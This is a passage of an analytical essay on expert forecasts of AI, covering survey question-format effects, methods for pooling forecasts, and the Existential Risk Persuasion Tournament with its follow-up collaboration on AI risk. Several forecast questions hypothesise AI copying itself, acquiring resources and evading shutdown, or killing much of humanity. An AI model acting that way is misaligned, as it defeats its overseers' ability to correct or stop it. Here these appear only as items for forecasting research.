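In the first format, the median respondent reached 50 percent after 20 years. In the second, the median answer was 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random to large groups, so the groups must have held similar views, and the difference comes from the question format.

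The numbers in the questions may be part of the reason. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years on the screen may take them as a hint about which dates are reasonable. A request for the year of a 90 percent chance presupposes that there is such a year, and a respondent who suspects that the milestone will never be reached can only type something enormous. Some evidently did. The average answer for a 50 percent chance was 1,310 years, and for a 90 percent chance it was about 457,000 years. (Other questioners ask separately whether the event ever happens.)

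So the difference between, say, 2047 and 2055 is not very meaningful. The change from one survey to the next is more trustworthy than the date, because AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions in the same two formats every time, so the effect of the format largely cancels. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Grace and colleagues also compared only the fixed-probability answers from the two years and found a highly significant shift.

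### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey asked about human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than people can. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do the whole job better and at lower cost than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

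The respondents put full automation of occupations 69 years later than machines being able to do every task. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation ought therefore to come first or at about the same time.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the every-task question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents also reach the occupation question after estimating when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thinking of a job that will be among the last to be automated, while the every-task question has no such lead-in.

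The raw answers let us check whether the first difference could be enough to explain the gap. On average, respondents in the fixed-year format gave machines a 55 percent chance of mastering every task within 40 years if no major disruption occurs. They gave full automation of labor a 25 percent chance within 50 years, without that condition. Suppose they regard the two milestones as the same event, and let q be the chance they assign to no major disruption occurring. Then the unconditional 25 percent must be at least q × 55 percent, so q is at most 45 percent. Respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science is more likely than not. A few may think so, but the average AI researcher probably doesn't.

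The run of questions about jobs seems a more likely cause. Someone who has just spent a minute thinking about surgeons, and then about the hardest job they can think of, has concrete obstacles in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task. If so, many respondents to the every-task question did not consider every task, and the later date deserves more attention than it usually gets. But the later date could instead be the less reliable one, because thinking about a surgeon's job may bring to mind patients, hospitals and regulators, which respondents are supposed to ignore.

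Changes in the two dates cast further doubt on the occupation figures. Between 2016 and 2022, the every-task date moved by one year, while the occupation date moved 28 years later. Then, by 2023, the occupation date had moved 48 years earlier. If the two milestones are nearly the same event, no news about AI could explain why their dates moved so differently between 2016 and 2022.

The shape of the pooled curve is part of the explanation. Using the survey team's method, Adamczewski calculated that the chance of full automation reaches 20 percent in 2051, 50 percent in 2110 (the published figure is 2116) and 80 percent in 2843. It rises by about 0.5 percentage points a year between 2051 and 2110, and by about 0.04 points a year between 2110 and 2843. If everyone's probabilities dropped by five points, the 50 percent date would move about ten years later at the first rate and about 120 years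 later at the second. So a modest change in what people believe can move that date by several decades.

The survey also allows a third estimate without asking for a date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone has worked for ten years and thinks her area has covered a third of the distance, the remaining two-thirds will take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation from the direct questions. The projections may be too long, since 60 percent of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there and only 17 percent said it had been slower. But each projection covers one area, and a machine can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, so the median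 doesn't confirm the 24-year estimate.

Most readers hear about only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date from either question. Six of those gave only the every-task date, and one also gave the date for occupations.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. To combine answers from people who were asked about different years and different probabilities, the survey team needs a full curve for each person. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with a long right tail, which has one parameter for shape and another for scale. A computer looks for the two parameters that make

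(p₁ − p̂₁)² + (p₂ − p̂₂)² + (p₃ − p̂₃)²

as small as possible. Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities in the person's three pairs, and p̂₁, p̂₂ and p̂₃ are the fitted curve's values at the same three years. The team then averages everybody's fitted curves year by year, which makes the result a linear pool.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of the three points but usually misses the third. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to hit two points and miss the one at 10 or 90 percent. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in 10 to one in 5,000.

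The sum of squares permits this because it penalises a ten-point miss equally wherever it occurs. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for each point is −[p log p̂ + (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)]. It heavily penalises a fitted probability close to 0 or 1 when the respondent's was not. For a stated probability of 90 percent, fitted values of 80 percent and 99.98 percent have nearly the same squared error. Once we subtract the loss that even a perfect fit incurs, the log loss for the second value is about fourteen times that for the first.

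He estimated that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor, and replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The pooled forecast hardly changed, either with these curves or when he tried the log loss or other standard distributions. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

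The choice of curve therefore matters little for the pooled date. It matters more for judging how sure individual respondents were, since the worst errors are in the tails.

### Two forecasters sixty years apart

How the curves are combined has a much larger effect, as an example with two forecasters shows. Suppose Ada's median date for a milestone is 2030 and Ben's is 2090. Each has a bell-shaped distribution with 80 percent of the probability within five years of the median, which is 2025 to 2035 for Ada and 2085 to 2095 for Ben.

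The linear pool averages their probabilities at each date. Ada gives a 50 percent chance that the milestone is reached by 2030 and Ben gives practically 0, so the pooled probability is 25 percent. By 2045 Ada's probability is close to 100 percent and Ben's is still close to 0, so the pooled probability is 50 percent. It stays there until about 2075, then climbs to 75 percent in 2090. The pooled distribution has two humps, one around each forecaster's median, with almost no probability between them.

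Quantile averaging instead averages the dates to which Ada and Ben assign the same probability. Their 10 percent dates are 2025 and 2085, which average 2055. Their medians average 2060, and their 90 percent dates average 2065. The resulting distribution has a single peak and puts an 80 percent chance on the decade from 2055 to 2065, although Ada and Ben both consider a date in that decade practically impossible.

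| Chance | Ada | Ben | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2085 | 2027 | 2055 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2090 | 2060, on a flat stretch | 2060 |
| 90% | 2035 | 2095 | 2093 | 2065 |

The example is symmetrical, so the linear pool's median is also 2060. A headline with only the 50 percent date would show no difference between the methods.

The linear pool's variance is the sum of individual uncertainty and disagreement, and quantile averaging leaves out the disagreement. Ada's and Ben's distributions each have a standard deviation of about 4 years, or a variance of about 15. Their means each lie 30 years from the overall mean, which adds 900. The linear pool therefore has a variance of about 915 and a standard deviation of about 30 years. The quantile average has a standard deviation of about 4 years, the same as each individual distribution.

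That is sometimes reasonable. Suppose Ada and Ben trust the same model of progress but estimate today's position from slightly different noisy data, and get medians of 2030 and 2036. The truth may well lie between them, just as the true temperature probably lies between two thermometer readings. Then 2033 is a sensible central date, and the linear pool would make the forecast look more uncertain than either person's data justify.

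This defence fails when the medians are 2030 and 2090. If both distributions accurately described independent measurement noise, the gap between the medians would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 years, and a gap of 60 years would essentially never occur. At least one distribution must therefore rest on a wrong model. Someone who can't tell which one is wrong should keep both peaks, as the linear pool does, and should also suspect that both ranges are too narrow, because neither pooling method corrects for that.

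Averaging dates has another weakness. When people get their dates from a rate of progress, the result depends on whether we average the dates or the rates. In the earlier example of a measure with 60 points to go, growth of five points a year gave a wait of 12 years and growth of three gave 20, which average 16. If we average the growth rates first, we get four points a year and a wait of 15 years. The gap widens as the slower rate approaches zero. A forecaster who expects the milestone never to arrive has no date to average, but a linear pool can still include that person.

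### The average curve and the middle curve

The survey's raw answers are too skewed for an average date to be useful. The mean wait for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Among a thousand respondents, a single answer of a million years adds a thousand years to the mean.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which averages log odds and converts the result back to a probability. It gives more weight to extreme answers than the linear pool does. For forecasts of 1 and 10 percent, the linear pool gives 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent. If the first forecast is 0.1 percent instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0 percent. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has grounds for such a low number. But many respondents answered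 0 or 100 percent, and with this method a single 0 makes the result 0, or undefined if someone else answered 100.

An analyst can avoid this by limiting extreme answers, for instance by raising everything below 1 percent to 1 percent, but the result then depends heavily on the limits she chooses. For these data, Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the linear pool if every answer is forced into the range from about 10 to 90 percent. He considers that severe, because half the respondents were asked for the dates by which they saw a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance.

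He settled on the median, taking the middle probability at each year instead of the average. Taking the middle year at each probability gives the same curve, which he suspected was a theorem but had not proved. For an odd number of continuous, rising curves, the middle probability for 2050 is at least 30 percent exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 30 percent by 2050, which is also exactly when the middle 30 percent date is no later than 2050. With only two forecasters, the median is the average, so the two methods would still give different answers for Ada and Ben.

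Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, treating them as two wordings of the same question and giving them equal weight. His preferred forecast is in the last row.

| Pooled forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of the gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average of the gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
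| Both questions, median of the flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The most striking change is that 2843 disappears. If a quarter of respondents give an event almost no chance for centuries, the average probability can't rise above about 75 percent in that time, however sure the others are. The median depends on how many doubters there are, not on how extreme their answers are. It therefore starts below the average and later rises above it, and it always gives a more confident forecast. The raw answers about occupations show the early part of this pattern, with an average probability of 25 percent and a median of 10 percent for 50 years ahead.

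This does not make the median more accurate. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, and chose it because it conveniently gives the same curve in both directions. He is much more confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they make almost no difference to the result.

The median can also shift sharply when answers split into two groups, as they do here. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities of full automation cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose 51 people out of 100 say 95 percent and 49 say 5 percent. The median is 95 percent. If two of the 51 switch to 5 percent, the median drops to 5 percent, while the average moves only from 50.9 to 49.1. The answers to the occupation question look a lot like Ada and Ben's, so the linear pool seems to summarize them better, even with its centuries-long tail. The answers about tasks have no such split, so the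 choice of method matters less.

Combining the two questions is debatable for a similar reason. A single date of 2073 hides that one wording gives 2047 and the other gives 2116. Adamczewski replies that readers will remember only one number anyway, and that if nobody supplies a combined date, they will pick whichever of the two suits them.

His code may already have affected the series. AI Impacts planned to use it for later surveys, and Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for machines being able to do every task as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. If AI Impacts recalculated the older dates for the new report, the recalculation could account for a small part of the move from 2047 to 2042.

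### How far apart the researchers are

The survey team's charts show the average curve with a narrow band around it, a 95 percent confidence interval. The band shows how much the average would vary if AI Impacts drew a new sample of researchers, though it is easily mistaken for the range of expert opinion. Four times as many respondents would make it about half as wide, even if they disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' views had converged.

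Adamczewski replaced the band with one showing the middle half of the individual curves, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For his combined milestone, the middle half of respondents' probabilities ranged from 1 to 60 percent by 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103. He also tried showing the middle 95 percent, which covered almost the whole chart.

Respondents also disagree about jobs that are much easier to picture. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30 to 90 percent.

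Some of this spread comes from how the questions were asked, because Adamczewski's range mixes answers to two definitions in two formats. If everyone would say 20 years in one format and 40 in the other, and half of them get each format, the results show a 20-year gap even though everyone agrees. He acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". The table of raw answers helps separate the two effects, since everyone in each row answered the same question. It still shows real disagreement, though less than the combined chart suggests. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance at every task, 15 percent of respondents said 7 or less and 15 percent said 50 or more.

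Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the every-task date moved 13 years earlier. In those 15 months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the progress of language models became front-page news. If the 2022 respondents underestimated how fast things were moving, most of them shared much of that error, and the economists' split of forecast error suggests that no measure of their disagreement would have revealed the shared part. The fourth survey was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, longer than the 15 months in which the forecast had moved 13 years.

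### Checking the dates against events

Nobody can score the forecast for 2047 yet, but the 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower milestones, including folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and building a payment-processing website from scratch. Each respondent answered questions about four, which gave around 250 estimates per milestone. The pooled forecast gave all but six at least a 50 percent chance of being reached within ten years. Those forecast to arrive by 2028 included building the website and fine-tuning a language model.

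These dates are close enough to test, but the resolution criterion makes them hard to test fairly. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system that does it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wants to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a milestone was feasible by then, and probably somewhat earlier, but the lack of one proves little, because the labs may have had other priorities. Comparing the forecasts with published demonstrations will thus tend to date the milestones too late and make the forecasters look too optimistic.

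Comparing one survey with the next has a similar flaw, because the forecast for a task can move later even if the task was achieved early. The survey asks how many years away a task is, so the earliest possible answer is the year of the survey. Suppose the 2016 forecast for a task was 2020 and a lab managed it in 2019. If AI Impacts asks again in 2022, even a perfectly informed respondent can't answer 2019, so the forecast moves later. AI Impacts deliberately kept all the old tasks on the list, including any that it thought were already done, which keeps the surveys comparable but makes this problem worse. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had moved later. Because of this flaw, that result is weaker evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than researchers expected in 2016.

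The changes between 2022 and 2023 are less affected by it, because only 15 months had passed. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average forecast moved one year earlier. The forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but that milestone was much further away to begin with. If a narrow task was seven years away in the summer of 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, it would be a little under five years away in October 2023, so the wait would have shrunk by about a third. The wait for machines that can do every task also shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Respondents seem to have raised their estimate of the general pace of progress and applied it to both near and distant milestones.

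If so, their errors on different milestones are probably correlated, and a lopsided score on the 39 tasks could result from many respondents making one mistake about the pace of progress.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, and published the results in 2022. Their survey might have shown whether opinion really stood still in those six years, but AI Impacts notes that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" shifts the forecast by 69 years, so a new definition could easily outweigh any real change of opinion in three years. The survey is useful evidence of what researchers thought in 2019, but it can't be added to AI Impacts' trend.

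## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: disagreement that discussion did not close

AI Impacts' respondents answer alone, without hearing why others chose dates decades away from theirs. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they talked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried such discussion with questions that divide people even more than dates do. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and skilled forecasters spent four months discussing how likely humanity is to suffer various disasters, including extinction caused by AI. They could win money by persuading each other.

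The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions were about political events less than two years away. The experts included AI researchers from leading labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

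### Paying people to persuade

The tournament had 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change and related subjects. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed forecast horizons of under 3 years, 10 years, and 30 years or more. Participants forecast individually and in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

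The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is an older way to get experts to revise their estimates. A coordinator collects anonymous estimates, shows everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and asks for new estimates, often for several rounds. Because the estimates are anonymous, junior panelists have no reason to defer to famous ones. But seeing the group's average can pull people towards it, so the estimates may converge without anybody having learned anything. In the tournament, participants argued with each other directly, and anyone who thought the group was wrong had a financial reason to explain why.

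Organisers can't pay forecasters for accuracy on a question that resolves in 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring instead, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgements. Suppose Ada has to guess the median probability that a group of superforecasters will give for extinction from AI, and her payment depends on how close she gets. If she expects them to study the evidence carefully, she can do well by studying it carefully herself, and the organisers can pay her as soon as the forecasts are in. But Ada is paid for predicting what the others believe, even if they are wrong, so if she knows of a danger they have overlooked, she does best by leaving it out of her forecast.

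The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This pattern could easily come from people assuming that others think as they do, so it may not be evidence that the lower probabilities are right. If the group's median is 1 percent, someone who believes 0.5 percent and guesses that the others agree will be close, while someone who believes 20 percent and guesses the same way will be far off. People with low estimates would then predict the group better whatever the true risk was.

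### Medians eight times apart

The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The medians for a catastrophe caused by AI, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. The experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases than the superforecasters did, but the groups differed most on AI.

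Discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

This lasting disagreement is odd in theory, because Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start with identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that identical priors are the doubtful assumption. Long before the tournament, an AI researcher and a specialist in forecasting elections probably had different ideas about how often the world changes suddenly.

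Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. The overestimates suggest a bias, but the difference between long-run and short-run forecasts does not by itself, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2060 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

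The groups disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive this century. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists:

| Year | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 87% | 74.8% |

If AI can't cause extinction without AGI, dividing each group's extinction forecast by its forecast for AGI by 2100 gives a rough chance of extinction given that AGI arrives. This is 3.4 percent for the experts and 0.5 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' figure is still nearly seven times as high, compared with eight times before the division, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2100 explains very little of the gap. Disagreement about when it will arrive may explain more, because the experts expected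 it sooner, which leaves more years for something to go wrong.

Even the disagreement about dates was small compared with each group's own uncertainty. Another question asked when an AI system would first be able to do several things, including reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human. The AI experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, a gap of 14 years. The experts' 90 percent range ran from 2029 to 2100 and the superforecasters' from 2035 to 2120, so each covered more than 70 years.

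The experts' medians are also unreliable because so few of them answered some questions. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 25 percent that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The institute later put the same question to 23 AI experts in a survey, and their median was 5 percent. The superforecasters' median was 2.75 percent in the tournament, from 34 people, and 3 percent in the survey, from 78. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, which may have made some people careless, but that would probably have affected the superforecasters too.

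### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

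| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. The midpoint of those dates was more than seven years too late. Because both groups erred in the same direction, the five-year gap between them couldn't reveal the error they shared.

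If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

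That may partly explain why the two groups had almost the same accuracy overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this pooled forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

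### Whether accurate forecasters worry more or less

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the near-term questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about AI, or mostly unworried, that would have been some evidence about the risk. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant.

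The strength of this evidence depends on how large a correlation the test could have detected. The sample was at most the tournament's 169 participants, and at that size a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. But 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look smaller. Suppose a quarter of the variance in accuracy scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would then show up as about 0.2, and a test on 169 people would fail to find it about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a strong relationship, but a modest one could well exist.

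The accuracy scores also combine different subjects, and someone may be good at forecasting hydrogen prices but bad at forecasting AI. If only the AI questions count, the more worried group, the experts, did better. This is a fair point in their favour, but it rests on a few outcomes that all depended on the same thing. Forecasting a test score is also a different task from judging whether a very capable system would kill people.

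The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the AI experts gave 9 percent and the superforecasters 1 percent. A yes would hurt the superforecasters' reputation much more than a no would help it, because the experts gave yes nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, while the probabilities the two groups gave no, 91 and 99 percent, are proportionally close.

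### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Critics doubted that the participants had really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant wrote that team discussion seemed to fall off as the tournament went on.

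So the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended most of this second group. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with under a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years.

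This is a form of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were as follows:

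| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. So some of the small convergence came from the news and would probably have happened without the discussions.

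With a gap this wide, the pooled forecast depends largely on the pooling method. A linear pool of the two final medians gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, their summaries of the opposing view mostly matched what the other side had said. The sceptics left out at least one of the worried group's arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024).

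Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34 percent said someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together. No experiment can test a forecast of the end of the world, so the participants in the AI project had to look for earlier events that would be informative.

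### Looking for a question that would settle it

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which it defined as questions that resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk in 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, then chose a few for longer study. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

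The second answer is a conditional forecast, and it implies a third. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28 percent. Her estimate if this doesn't happen, x, must satisfy

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%

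which makes x 15.7 percent. Her possible estimates after 2030 have to average out to what she believes today, so she can't expect to become more worried or less. She can only expect to become more certain.

A good crux therefore removes a lot of uncertainty. For a probability p, the study's measure of uncertainty equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.217 now. It will be 0.258 if the event happens and 0.189 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.213 when weighted by her probabilities. She expects the answer to remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty, which would have made it one of the better questions for the worried group.

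Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answer to each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant. The question that narrowed it most was whether the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For the median pair, it reduced the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5 percent.

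The group medians show why the gap shrank so little. The sceptics gave the event a 1 percent chance and the worried group gave it 25 percent. If it happened, the sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 percent to only 1 percent, while the worried group's would be 25 percent. If it didn't happen, the worried group's estimate would fall to about 23 percent and the sceptics' would stay the same.

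Some of this follows from arithmetic. It would be inconsistent for someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent to see more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of holding a 1 percent estimate already averages out to 0.1 percent. People who are nearly certain must therefore expect the answer to nearly every question to barely change their estimates.

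Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate of the risk based on whether the US economy averaged 4 percent growth to 2030, or whether a US law required developers to test AI systems before deployment. Both groups expected strong progress in AI coding, but the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12 percent with or without it. So a sceptic could accept that AI had beaten her forecasts on MATH and MMLU and still see no reason to change her estimate of the risk.

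The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5 percent or more in 2030. The worried group's was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't react at all if the alignment researchers did so. Relying on peers may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, but it doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

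The 5 percent is the effect of one question. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprising events together, which might close more of the gap. They may also have missed better questions, although they considered some that AI experts had proposed in a separate project. That project's report, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), describes how interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters produced 75 forecasting questions.

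### The rest of the gap

Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030, and in particular after AI had become very capable. The median answers to some of the study's longer-term questions make this clear:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
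| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agree almost exactly about the milestone but disagree about how long it would take to get from there to AI systems far beyond human ability, how often such systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The study did not measure how much each of these disagreements contributes to the gap.

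Rosenberg and colleagues take the similar answers for the next thousand years as substantial evidence that the disagreement is partly about timing. That seems right, but the question also broadened the bad outcomes to include a halving of the population and very low human well-being. If the sceptics think these are much more likely than extinction, their answer would rise even over a short period. Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, we can't tell from the figures how much each change mattered.

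The authors attribute these differences to different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

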